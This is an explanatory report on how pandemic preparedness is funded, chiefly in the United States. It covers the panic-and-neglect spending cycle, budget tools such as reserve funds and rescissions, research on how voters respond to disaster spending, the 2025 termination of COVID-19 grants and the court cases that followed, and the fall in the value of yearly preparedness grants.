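# Boom-and-bust funding of pandemic preparedness and ring-fenced budget designs

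## How preparedness is paid for, and why the money falls between outbreaks

Pandemic preparedness is the staff, plans, laboratories, surveillance and stocks that a government maintains before an outbreak, as distinct from its response once people fall ill. Government spending on preparedness has tended to jump after an outbreak and fall in the years between outbreaks, when preparedness shows no visible result. Several countries and international bodies have tried to even out this cycle by ring-fencing the money, which means reserving it for one purpose by law or contract. They have approved funding years in advance, set up permanent funds and special agencies, charged levies and required firms to hold stock, with very uneven results.

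### What the money buys

The World Bank set up the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The group's 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, lists the minimum a country needs: public health law, a trained and equipped workforce, a surveillance system, working national laboratories and some way for ministries to act together. Most governments also keep a stock of medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment).

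Nearly all of this needs continual spending. Epidemiologists draw salaries every month, freezers and sequencing machines need service contracts, masks and drugs expire, and plans become less useful as the people who rehearsed them change jobs. Peter Sands, the banker who chaired the working group, wrote that preparedness is "not a one-off, but an ongoing requirement". A $20 million grant can build a laboratory but cover none of the $5 million a year it costs to run. The group nonetheless advised donors to concentrate on buildings and other one-off items in most poor countries and to leave recurrent spending, wherever possible, to the governments they help. This is a sensible division of labour, but it makes the governments with the least money to spare responsible for the spending that is hardest to sustain.

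Preparedness requires fairly small sums. The working group estimated that better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person per year in a country whose health system functions reasonably well, and more where primary care is missing. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) put investment in preparedness on the order of $10 billion a year, against trillions in losses from COVID-19. Poverty may explain why some countries never build much capacity, but it does not explain why rich countries build capacity and then cut it.

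### The kinds of public money

Under budget law, a government can fund the same program in many ways, which differ in who must act, and how often, to keep the money coming. For example, a hypothetical country's outbreak laboratories might need $50 million a year.

| Term | Meaning | What happens to the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Money a legislature votes afresh each year | Parliament votes $50 million for this year and promises nothing for the next |
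| Emergency supplemental | A one-off sum that a legislature votes outside the yearly budget during a crisis | An outbreak begins and the laboratories get an extra $200 million, once |
| Multi-year appropriation | Money a legislature votes once that an agency may spend over more than one year | The laboratories may spread the $200 million over four years |
| Advance appropriation | Money a legislature votes now that becomes available in later budget years | This year's budget act already contains $50 million for each of the next three years |
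| Mandatory spending | Money that a permanent law provides each year without a new vote | A statute pays $50 million every year until parliament amends it |
| Dedicated levy | A charge whose proceeds go to a named fund instead of the general budget | Drug importers pay a fee that brings the laboratory fund $50 million a year |
| Reserve fund | Money that a government holds back until a defined event or decision releases it | $100 million waits until the health minister declares an emergency |
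| Stock-holding duty | A legal obligation on firms, hospitals or authorities to keep a minimum stock | Hospitals must hold three months of test kits, and that cost leaves the laboratory budget |

Preparedness can lose money under any of these arrangements. Parliament can pass a rescission, a law that cancels money it has already voted, to take back $80 million of the supplemental that the laboratories have not yet spent. A transfer moves voted money to another account or purpose, as when the minister sends $10 million to hospitals with a deficit. An offset cuts one programme to pay for another, as when parliament reduces the statutory $50 million to $40 million and spends the difference on cancer drugs. Supplanting is harder to see. If the levy brings in its $50 million and the finance ministry withdraws the old annual appropriation of $50 million, the laboratories have a protected fund but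 no more money than before.

### Six outbreaks and a phrase

Six alarms account for most of the surges in spending. The working group supplies the counts for SARS, H1N1, Ebola and Zika.

- SARS, 2003: a virus nobody had seen before spread quickly around the globe and killed 774 of the 8,098 people it infected.
- H5N1 bird flu, 2005: many experts thought, as the risk-communication adviser Sandman recalls in *Pandemic Flu and Other Infectious Diseases Index*, that a pandemic might be near and catastrophically severe.
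- H1N1 swine flu, 2009: Mexico and the United States detected the virus in April, and by December it had reached 208 countries.
- Ebola, 2014: the epidemic killed 11,310 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, more than 500 of them medical staff.
- Zika, 2016: women who caught the virus in pregnancy gave birth to children with abnormally small heads and brain damage, in 2,971 confirmed cases.
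- COVID-19, 2020: a new coronavirus passed easily from person to person and spread worldwide before anyone had a vaccine.

People who work in global health call this pattern "panic and neglect". The working group, which used the phrase in the title of its 2017 report, defined it as "throwing money and resources at the problem" in a serious outbreak, then failing to fund preparedness once the headlines move on. The phrase has no single author. *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (Duck of Minerva, 2020) recounts that Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca wrote of a "Fear-Apathy Cycle" in 2016. Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, told the Skoll World Forum in Oxford that the world goes through "panic, neglect, panic, neglect" (Devex, *Pandemic response a cycle of panic and neglect, says World Bank president*). The working group's reference list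 dates that speech to 2015, but a World Bank blog post from the spring of 2017 calls it recent. *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness* (Yamey, Schäferhoff, Aars et al., 2017) described "cycles of panic followed by neglect". Brundtland and Sy (2019) repeated the warning in October 2019, some months before the COVID-19 shutdowns.

Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) gives three years of figures for international aid to what it calls global functions, meaning work such as vaccine research and outbreak control that benefits many countries at once. These functions received 23% of donors' health funding in 2013 ($5.9 billion), 29% in 2015 after Ebola ($7.3 billion) and 24% in 2017 ($7.0 billion). The paper interprets this as panic followed by neglect, and attributes most of the rise to epidemic money. The rise is clear enough,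 but the fall is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Funding fell by only $0.3 billion, and the share dropped mainly because total health aid grew, from about $25 billion to about $29 billion on the same figures. National budgets show the pattern more clearly, especially in the United States, where emergency appropriations have run to billions of dollars at a time.

### Why cuts follow

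Sands wrote of preparedness that "the mark of success is that nothing happens", but a budget official who sees nothing happening can conclude that the danger was never there. Policymakers have repeatedly made this mistake with malaria. Brookings counts 75 resurgences of the disease in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, most of them after policymakers withdrew money because malaria seemed to be under control.

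Timing also discourages spending on preparedness. Fan and colleagues point to time preference, the tendency to value rewards now over benefits later. Electoral terms strengthen that tendency. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, cites modelling that puts the chance of a respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at roughly 20% over the next decade, or about 9% in a four-year term if the risk is spread evenly. The odds are therefore about ten to one that a later government will get the benefit of the preparedness a government pays for now.

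Preparedness also has to compete for money in every annual budget, and Sands observed in a World Bank blog post that some other health priority always offers "more immediately visible results". Losing one year's funding can break up a laboratory team that took five years to train. In addition, part of the benefit of preparedness goes to other countries, which did not pay for it.

Some cuts may correct earlier overspending rather than reflect neglect. Bonneux, in *Preventing iatrogenic pandemics of panic. Do it in a NICE way*, called the plans against bird flu and swine flu largely a waste of money because both threats caused little human suffering. H5N1 had not become a human pandemic by 2014, when Sandman reviewed the threat. But an unused stockpile is poor evidence that the risk was small, and Sharma and colleagues still rank influenza as the greatest pandemic threat, with H5N1 now spreading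 among dairy cattle. Bonneux's criticism is stronger when applied to particular purchases than to keeping laboratories and staff.

### What voters reward

All this assumes that politicians gain little from preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested the assumption on American elections. They matched federal spending on disaster relief and disaster preparedness in 3,141 counties with damage records and with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Their basic equation, for county $c$ and election $t$, was

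$\text{Vote}_{ct} = \alpha + \beta_1 \text{Damage}_{ct} + \beta_2 \text{Relief}_{ct} + \beta_3 \text{Preparedness}_{ct} + \beta_4 \text{Vote}_{c,t-1} + \gamma_c + \eta_t + u_{ct}$

Vote is the percentage of votes cast for the president's party. The damage and spending terms are logarithms of dollars per person over the three years before the election. The term $\gamma_c$ controls for permanent differences between counties and $\eta_t$ controls for differences between election years, so the estimates come from changes within counties.

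Relief spending won votes for the president's party. In a fuller version of the equation, which also counts earlier preparedness money, the coefficient on relief was 0.454 (standard error 0.133). Raising relief from $1 to $10 a head gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for roughly $27,000. The coefficient on preparedness was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there is no clear evidence that cutting preparedness lost the party votes.

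Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime, after discounting and depreciation. These figures are averages, and the two researchers concede that the next project would probably return less than the best ones did. The federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

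Short time horizons, the usual explanation, may not fully explain why voters behaved this way. Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when these began and ended within one presidential term, and relief in the final year counted for about as much as relief over three years. They did respond to relief paid to individuals, but not to collective relief such as debris removal. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data could not show whether such payments for preparedness would also have won votes.

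Public attention to a risk also fades after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents placed repair of the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection the top concern. The two polls used different questions, but the wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Later work has accepted the finding about elections more readily than the conclusion that voters are foolish. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that voters in presidential and governors' races from 1970 to 2006 punished incumbents for severe weather damage but reacted far more strongly to how officials responded. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a model to show that underspending can occur even when voters are fully rational. In the model, voters know that incumbents spend too little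 on prevention but re-elect them anyway because they cannot see politicians' motives.

In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would do the reverse. Respondents then rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. A second survey in 2023 found about the same support for prevention whether the question concerned natural or public health disasters. Voters also approved 82% of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of comparable referendums in general, though 11 is a small sample.

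The two sets of findings are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them, because the survey told every respondent what the governor had spent, and in a real election hardly anyone knows. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) likewise found in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators, however, typically believe that voters care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Short argues in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials who fear a backlash are wrong. They may be, but a politician can safely cut a popular programme if nobody notices. Support for more spending also fell as COVID-19 receded, by 6.6 points for prevention and 3.0 for relief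 between 2021 and 2023. None of this is direct evidence on pandemic budgets, since the 2009 study covered floods, storms and earthquakes, and the surveys measured stated preferences.

### Four tests for protected money

If voters will not notice when preparedness money disappears, the fund's design has to protect it. Four tests measure how well a design protected the money.

Suppose two countries each set up a ten-year fund to staff laboratories and keep 60 million masks ready. Prices rise by 4% a year. Country A promises a flat $100 million a year and pays it in full, but from the sixth year its health ministry spends $30 million of each payment on ordinary hospital bills and stops replacing expired masks. Country B promises $100 million in the first year, rising with prices after that. It pays only 80% of what it promised, all of it spent on laboratories and masks. An outbreak begins in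 year eleven.

| Test | Question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount delivered | How much of the promised money did the fund receive? | 100% | 80% |
| Value after inflation | What did the last payment buy, compared with the first? | 70% as much | The same |
| Purpose kept | How much went to the purpose in the law, on top of ordinary funding? | 85% | 100% |
| Readiness when the next outbreak came | What was there and working on the day? | 15 million usable masks | 54 million usable masks |

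An auditor who checked only payments would approve of Country A, which met its promise in full but had only a quarter of its masks. Country B was nearly ready, even though it broke its promise every year. The purpose test needs the words "on top of ordinary funding" to rule out supplanting. A fund can spend every dollar on laboratories and still add nothing if the ordinary laboratory budget shrinks by the same amount.

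Readiness matters most and is the hardest to measure. Think Global Health cites cross-country research on COVID-19 that found no meaningful link between conventional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, and how countries fared, but did find one for trust in government. Death rates are therefore a poor way to judge a fund. The readiness test is narrower and covers whether the staff and stocks that the money was meant to maintain existed when the outbreak came, worked, and reached the people who needed them in time.

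## Emergency money in the United States after bird flu, Ebola and COVID-19

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US federal public health agency, depends largely on annual appropriations in ordinary years. When an outbreak alarms Congress, lawmakers approve emergency supplemental funding for CDC and other parts of its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Congress did this for five diseases between 2005 and 2021.

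After a hurricane, a presidential declaration can make money available from the standing Disaster Relief Fund. HHS could not use that fund against H1N1, Ebola or Zika, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). Each time, Congress had to vote new money or the money had to come from another health programme.

### Five requests to Congress

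The bird flu figures below come from *Pandemic Influenza* (Lister, 2007). The H1N1 and Zika figures come from *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

| Disease | White House request | What Congress voted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 bird flu | $7.1 billion, 1 November 2005 | $3.8 billion in December 2005 and $2.3 billion in June 2006 | Two months for the first part, seven for the second |
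| H1N1 swine flu | $1.5 billion, 30 April 2009, and $2 billion more on 2 June | $7.65 billion, 24 June 2009 | Eight weeks |
| Ebola | About $6.2 billion, November 2014 | About $5.4 billion, December 2014 | Six weeks |
| Zika | $1.89 billion, 22 February 2016 | $933 million for HHS, 29 September 2016 | Seven months |
| COVID-19 | $2.5 billion, February 2020 | $8.3 billion in March 2020, in the first of six laws | Under two weeks |

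Congress gave more than the White House wanted for H1N1 and COVID-19, which were spreading from person to person around the world, and less for the other three.

The bird flu request covered several years of funding for a pandemic that had not started. The White House wanted $3.2 billion for HHS in fiscal 2006, $2.3 billion in 2007 and $1.2 billion in 2008, mostly to expand vaccine manufacturing in the United States. (A federal fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.) Congress approved the first instalment but not the other two. HHS asked for the second again in February 2006 and got it in June. Congress had still not approved the third when Lister wrote in late November 2007.

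By then the flu money had become caught up in disputes over other issues. Two bills in 2007 that mainly funded the war in Iraq each contained $625 million for pandemic flu. President Bush vetoed one, and Congress took the flu money out of the other before passing it. The White House had objected to treating "avian flu preparedness" as emergency spending because its regular request for fiscal 2008, for $1.19 billion, already covered the work. Congress put $764 million for HHS's emergency account into a large health and education bill, which Bush also vetoed.

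HHS's designated pandemic flu funding fell from $5.68 billion in fiscal 2006 to $100 million in fiscal 2007. Some of the drop is harmless, since building a factory is a one-time expense, and HHS may have found more money in its general budget. But the administration clearly thought more work remained, because it was still asking for over $1 billion for the following year.

HHS declared an emergency over H1N1 on 26 April 2009, and the White House asked for new money four days later. Congress approved $7.65 billion, of which $1.85 billion was for H1N1 itself and $5.8 billion was for preparing for and responding to an influenza pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service, CDC spent $600 million on its own response and passed $1.4 billion to state and local governments.

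Congress included the Ebola money in the regular budget law of December 2014. CDC received $1.77 billion for work at home and abroad, and sent at least $259 million of it to state and local agencies through two existing grant programmes. Neither this money nor the Zika supplemental produced a lasting rise in CDC's ordinary budget. From fiscal 2011 to fiscal 2021, its core public health funding mostly stayed between $6.5 billion and $8 billion in cash terms, while consumer prices rose by about a fifth. When a supplemental ran out, CDC was therefore left with roughly the same ordinary budget as before, but with less purchasing power.

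### Paying for Zika with Ebola money

Much of the Ebola money was still unspent when Zika reached the Americas. Congress argued over the Zika request from February to September 2016. In April, without waiting for Congress, the White House redirected $589 million to Zika, about $510 million of it from Ebola funds.

Redirecting Ebola money to Zika took time. Federal agencies may spend an appropriation only on purposes that Congress has authorised, so HHS officials had to check that the wording of the Ebola law covered Zika vaccines and blood-safety technology. They also had to work out what would happen to the projects that were expecting the money. Officials told GAO that, even with the redirected money, their work on Zika vaccines, tests and blood safety fell behind until the supplemental appropriation arrived.

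Some needs received no federal money. CDC wanted to produce advice on Zika for pregnant women in Puerto Rico, where most of that year's 41,680 US cases occurred, but it could not find a budget it could use. It eventually paid with private donations through the CDC Foundation, a charity that Congress set up to support the agency.

HHS has limited general power to move money between accounts. In fiscal 2023 it could transfer up to 1% of an appropriation, and could not raise any receiving account by more than 3%. Officials said they usually commit this allowance to ordinary programmes at the start of the year. Asking Congress for supplemental funding can take two to three months of preparation and approvals, and the people who write the request are often also running the response.

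HHS took money from preparedness programmes again in 2022, when mpox (formerly monkeypox) spread in the United States. It bought more than 1.5 million vials of vaccine with $472 million from Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures against biological, chemical and nuclear threats, and from a programme for radiological and nuclear medicines. Officials warned that both programmes would need more money later to stay effective. In its next budget request, HHS proposed restoring only part of the $472 million.

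Unspent Ebola money served as an improvised reserve, and it would have been odd to leave it unused while women in Puerto Rico were catching Zika. But some of it was meant to build defences against the next Ebola outbreak. Under the purpose test, any money moved to the Zika response counts as lost to its original aim unless Congress later replaced it.

### COVID-19 and the 2023 rescissions

Congress provided far more money for COVID-19. Federal public health agencies received roughly $415 billion from five 2020 laws and the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Health Funding and the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* (2023). Most of it was for the pandemic itself, including payments to hospitals and vaccine purchases. By September 2024, CDC had awarded $59.6 billion in COVID-19 grants to state, tribal and local agencies, a total that includes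 some regular appropriations.

Congress let the agencies spend much of this money over several years and designated part of the 2021 funds for general public health work. The largest example is a CDC grant for staff and data systems. CDC expects to give 107 health departments and their national partners about $5 billion over five years, including roughly $3.5 billion of Rescue Plan money. The grant ends on 30 November 2027, and health departments that used it to hire permanent staff may then have no money to pay them.

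Congress began taking money back before the grants had ended. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023, which was mainly a deal to raise the federal debt limit, rescinded money from all six COVID-19 laws. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates of the rescissions from the main health accounts add up to about $13.2 billion, including $9.9 billion from HHS's central emergency account and $1.5 billion from CDC.

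The rescissions equaled about 3% of $415 billion, but a larger share of what remained, because they applied only to money that agencies had not yet obligated, meaning committed by contract or grant. CDC told recipients of a five-year grant for disease intervention specialists, who trace the contacts of infected people, that the last two years of funding would not be available. The Indian Health Service lost $419 million. Congress exempted $714 million for genomic sequencing and surveillance and over $7 billion for testing and related work.

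The 2023 law favoured agencies that had committed their multi-year money quickly over those that had kept some for later. Congress cancelled more Rescue Plan money in its budget laws for fiscal 2024 and 2025, but the Congressional Research Service could not determine how much of that money the CDC lost.

### The grant terminations of 2025

The 2023 law left in place grants that agencies had already awarded. After a change of administration, however, HHS announced on 24 March 2025 that it would stop paying the remaining COVID-19 public health grants to state and local governments. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Dallas County, Texas v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2026) puts the cancelled sum at over $11 billion, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *Termination of Public Health Grants* puts it at nearly $12 billion.

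HHS's reason was that the pandemic had ended, and its spokesman said the department would no longer spend billions on "a non-existent pandemic". But much of the work had already expanded beyond COVID-19. Dallas County had used its grant to hire laboratory staff and maintain software for tracking test results. After the federal emergency expired in May 2023, new terms allowed staff to work on other respiratory diseases as long as COVID-19 remained part of the effort. The county's budget under the grant rose twice after that date, and Texas extended the grant to July 2026. Congress had written the original laws to "prevent, prepare for, and respond to coronavirus", a term it defined to include any other coronavirus with pandemic potential.

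According to Dallas County's complaint, HHS chose which grants to cut based on whether the money came from COVID-19 laws, without reviewing them individually. The pandemic had made this money easy to obtain, but the link to COVID-19 also made the grants easy to identify and gave HHS a simple argument for cutting them. This order would not have affected a laboratory doing the same work with money from the regular budget.

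*Harris County v RFK* (2025), an opinion in a related case, records that the terminations forced state and local governments to lay off staff and suspend programmes. The effect in Dallas is less clear. The county told the court that its laboratory had lost five posts because of funding cuts, but the terminated grant had paid for only two permanent employees, and HHS had cancelled another of the county's grants on the same day.

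### What the courts decided

Recipients that sued early won court orders protecting their funding. Twenty-five states and other jurisdictions sued in federal court in Rhode Island on 1 April 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Colorado v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The court halted the terminations within days, and on 16 May it ordered HHS to restore the plaintiffs' funding while the case continued. HHS appealed in July and dropped the appeal about two weeks later.

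Four local governments and a public employees' union sued in Washington, DC, that same April. In June 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper blocked some of the terminations for the plaintiffs but refused to extend the order nationwide, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Harris County, TX v. Robert F. Kennedy, Jr*. He reasoned that Congress had meant the money to outlast the pandemic, because in 2023 it had reviewed the COVID-19 funds, taken back some uncommitted money and left existing grants alone. Even after the order, some grants that ran through the state of Texas stalled because federal officials would not pay certain administrative costs.

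Dallas County filed its own suit about nine months after the terminations and fared worse. On 23 July 2026 Cooper refused to order the grant temporarily restored, partly because the county had waited so long to sue and its evidence of harm was vague. He also refused to dismiss the case.

All these suits depend on which court may hear them. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the federal government for more than $10,000 belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which deals in money damages. If a grant counts as a contract, an ordinary federal court cannot order the government to keep paying it. A federal court in Illinois took that view in March 2026, in a separate suit by four states over about $600 million of public health grants. Relying on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, the *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) denied the states' motion so far as it sought to enforce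 payment of terminated grants. An earlier order, in February, had protected the grants, according to *Judge temporarily blocks HHS from rescinding public health grants* (Schoenbaum, 2026). Dallas County may have an unexpected advantage because it received its money through Texas and had no contract with the federal government. Cooper concluded that it therefore probably could not use the claims court and could keep its case in his court.

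The leading case concerns the Environmental Protection Agency's cancellation of awards to several nonprofits from a $20 billion climate grant programme. On 4 August 2026 the full federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the cancellation was improper (Phillis, 2026, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*). Cooper had paused the main arguments in both of his public health cases to wait for that decision. The government then asked the Supreme Court to review it, and by 3 December 2026 the justices had not said whether they would (Johansson, 2026, *EPA climate grants*). The Rhode Island case may also have to wait, because in September the parties asked for a pause until the Supreme Court dealt with a petition in another case. *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions* (Phillis, 2026) reports the government's view that a win in the climate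 case could help it defeat other grant suits.

In late 2026 the early plaintiffs still had court orders in their favour, but no court had finally decided whether the terminations were lawful. By the Congressional Research Service's count, HHS had listed 444 terminated CDC grants with $5.78 billion unspent by May 2026. Grants restored by court order may explain much of the gap between that figure and the original $11 billion. A laboratory that wins its case may already have lost its trained staff. Congress has responded mildly, by requiring HHS in its fiscal 2026 budget law to tell the appropriations committees at least three days before it terminates a grant.

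### The plans that Congress did not fund

While the emergency money was still being spent, the Biden administration sought separate funding to prepare for the next pandemic. *American Pandemic Preparedness*, a White House plan of September 2021, proposed $65.3 billion over seven to ten years for vaccines, treatments, tests, early warning and other defences. In March 2022 the president's budget asked for $88.2 billion in mandatory spending over five years, but Congress funded neither proposal.

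Congress was more willing to pass laws on how HHS should organise itself. In January 2022, Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, drafted a preparedness bill that would make the CDC director subject to Senate confirmation and require a strategic plan every four years. The Hill's *Government watchdog faults HHS leadership for sustained public health crisis failures* noted that the bill would authorise programmes without directly providing new money. Authorisation allows Congress to fund a programme in a later budget but does not require it to. A version of the bill became law that December.

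Some members of Congress wanted to reform the health agencies and oversee them more closely before adding money, and some thought CDC should return to a narrower set of core tasks. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2023 that some states and localities' own laws and procedures had made it hard to hire people with the Rescue Plan money they already had. These are good reasons to release money gradually and attach conditions, but weaker reasons to provide none, since hiring is even harder when nobody can promise that a post will last.

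CDC came out of the pandemic with a larger core budget, which rose by 9.0% in fiscal 2022 and 11.2% in fiscal 2023, a larger gain than in the whole previous decade. The budget has since been almost flat in cash terms, at $9.25 billion in fiscal 2024 and $9.23 billion in fiscal 2026, so inflation has been eroding the gain. The Trump administration has proposed a cut of about 18% for fiscal 2027, after adjusting for programmes it wants to move out of CDC.

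### Two reserve funds

Congress has twice created a reserve fund so that HHS could act before supplemental funding arrived. One, the Public Health Emergency Fund, dates from 1983. HHS may use it against any health emergency, from disease to hurricanes to radiation, once the health secretary declares an emergency or finds a significant potential for one. Its rules make it the more flexible of the two funds, but it has been nearly empty for decades. Congress put money into it in 1987 and 1993, and HHS last used it in 1993, against an outbreak of hantavirus, a lung disease that rodents spread.

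A 2020 bill to give the fund $5 billion did not become law, and HHS did not get the $50 million it requested for fiscal 2024. The fund's balance in 2026 was $56,508.

After the long wait for Zika funding, Congress set up the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund at CDC in 2018. The health secretary can release the money by declaring a public health emergency, or by finding that an infectious disease emergency is likely to occur imminently and could threaten national security or Americans' health. CDC must notify the appropriations committees before using the fund, send them a detailed spending plan within 15 days and update it every 90 days. The CDC director may also transfer the money to the National Institutes of Health or to HHS's emergency account. Unspent money carries over from year to year.

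The deposit figures come from GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and the figures for uses up to May 2023 come from GAO. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Regular deposit | Supplemental deposit | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 85 | 600 | 104.4, all for COVID-19 |
| 2021 | 10 | 0 | 17.8, all for Ebola |
| 2022 | 20 | 0 | 10.7, for Ebola and mpox |
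| 2023 | 35 | 0 | 77.9 by May, mostly for mpox |
| 2024 to 2026 | 25 a year | 0 | About 94 from June 2023 to March 2026, inferred from the change in the balance |

The fund has helped the government respond faster. The health secretary opened it for COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, nine days before declaring a public health emergency and about six weeks before the first supplemental. CDC's spending from it included airport screening, quarantine and laboratory equipment. In 2021 CDC used the fund to help health workers in Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo trace and vaccinate people exposed to Ebola. HHS officials told GAO that this helped contain the outbreak and that they had moved faster than they could against Zika. These officials rely on the fund, so they are not neutral judges of it, but the COVID-19 dates support their claim about speed.

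The fund was small, however. Before the 2020 supplementals, it had received $135 million and lost $30 million in a transfer, which left about $105 million. CDC used nearly all of that, $104.4 million, on COVID-19. Federal health agencies eventually received about $4,000 from the emergency laws for every dollar from the reserve.

Smaller outbreaks are a fairer test of the present reserve fund, which contained $541.3 million in March 2026. A fund of that size could have provided CDC's entire $394 million share of the Zika supplemental on the first day instead of after seven months. It would have covered a little under a third of CDC's Ebola money.

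The fund is this large only because Congress added $600 million during the COVID-19 pandemic. Regular deposits over eight years total $275 million, an average of $34 million a year, while about $334 million has left the fund. Without that addition, the fund, which was meant to reduce dependence on supplemental appropriations, would have run out of money. Congress exempted its COVID-19 deposits from the 2023 rescissions, so the fund kept them.

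During the mpox outbreak in the summer of 2022, the fund held about $600 million, and the law allowed CDC to transfer some of it to the account that then financed HHS's preparedness office. HHS still bought most of its extra vaccine with money from BioShield and the nuclear medicines programme. Officials explained that they generally used the reserve only when they had no other option, to save it for future threats. That is a sensible way to manage a reserve that Congress refills at $25 million a year, but it means that ordinary preparedness programmes lose money first.

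Even a much bigger reserve fund would not pay for most of what preparedness requires, because the secretary can use it only when an emergency has begun or seems imminent. It cannot pay for laboratory staff or replace expired masks between emergencies. Dallas County could not have used it to keep its laboratory posts in 2025.

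## Yearly US grants to health departments and hospitals

Emergency funding rises and falls with outbreaks, but two federal grant programmes, one for state and local health departments and one for hospitals, have paid for preparedness every year since the early 2000s. Both depend on annual appropriations, and neither rises automatically with prices. Neither is ring-fenced, so a ring-fenced fund should at least do better than they have.

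### What the grants pay for

The September 11 attacks of 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed showed how little health departments could do in an emergency. Many had poor communications and no real-time disease surveillance, according to CDC's *Mobilizing State by State*. In 2002 Congress funded the Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme, through which CDC makes grants to every state, to Chicago, Los Angeles County, New York City and Washington, DC, and to eight territories and Pacific island states.

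The state grants pay all or part of the salaries of nearly 6,000 preparedness staff, according to *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (McKillop and Lieberman, 2024). The grants also helped build the Laboratory Response Network, whose laboratories can quickly identify dangerous pathogens, and they support the distribution of vaccines and drugs.

The Hospital Preparedness Program began under another name as a defence against bioterrorism. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the preparedness office within HHS, now runs it. ASPR pays state health departments, which pass the money to health care coalitions. These are local networks of hospitals, ambulance services, health departments and emergency managers. When 18 tornadoes hit central Oklahoma in April 2023, the organisation leading one coalition moved the residents of a destroyed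 nursing home within hours.

Both grants come with conditions. In a February 2026 audit, GAO counted 34 required activities for the state grants and 29 for the hospital grants. Some recur, so over five years a health department must complete 103 tasks for the state grants and 80 for the hospital grants. The tasks include exercises for a large biological incident, a plan for hiring staff quickly in an emergency and an exercise in moving patients between hospitals.

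### Two decades of falling value

The fullest early series for the state programme is the budget line for state and local preparedness in CDC's *Strengthening the Nation's Emergency Response State by State*. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from McKillop and Lieberman. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the right-hand column adjusts them for inflation using the US consumer price index.

| Fiscal year | State and local preparedness | In 2024 dollars |
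|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 940 | 1,639 |
| 2003 | 1,039 | 1,771 |
| 2004 | 918 | 1,525 |
| 2005 | 919 | 1,476 |
| 2006 | 823 | 1,281 |
| 2007 | 767 | 1,160 |
| 2008 | 746 | 1,087 |
| 2009 | 747 | 1,092 |
| 2022 | 715 | 766 |
| 2023 | 735 | 757 |
| 2024 | 735 | 735 |

This budget line fell by 29% in cash terms between 2003 and 2024, and by 59% after inflation. Much of the decline happened without any decision to cut funding. Even if Congress had approved $1,039 million every year, rising prices would have reduced its value by 41%.

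Funding also fell fastest in the early years. By 2009 it was 38% below its 2003 level, despite SARS and the bird flu alarm in between.

Emergency flu money partly hid this decline. CDC added $100 million of pandemic flu money to the state grants in fiscal 2005, $225 million in 2006 and $175 million in 2007. Over those three years, its regular awards fell from $863 million to $722 million. The flu money appears to have supplanted regular funding, though these figures alone cannot prove that Congress cut the regular grants because of it. Either way, health departments did not get the full benefit of the extra money, and the regular budget did not recover when the flu money stopped.

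The hospital series has more gaps. The 2003 figure comes from Trust for America's Health (2023), a nonprofit that campaigns for more public health funding, and the 2018 and 2019 figures come from the group's *Hospital Preparedness Program* (2019). The 2020 figure comes from Barnett, Knieser and colleagues' *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* (2020).

| Fiscal year | Hospital preparedness | In 2024 dollars |
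|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 515 | 878 |
| 2015 | 255 | 337 |
| 2017 | 255 | 326 |
| 2018 | 265 | 330 |
| 2019 | 265 | 325 |
| 2020 | 275.5 | 334 |
| 2023 | 305 | 314 |
| 2024 | 305 | 305 |

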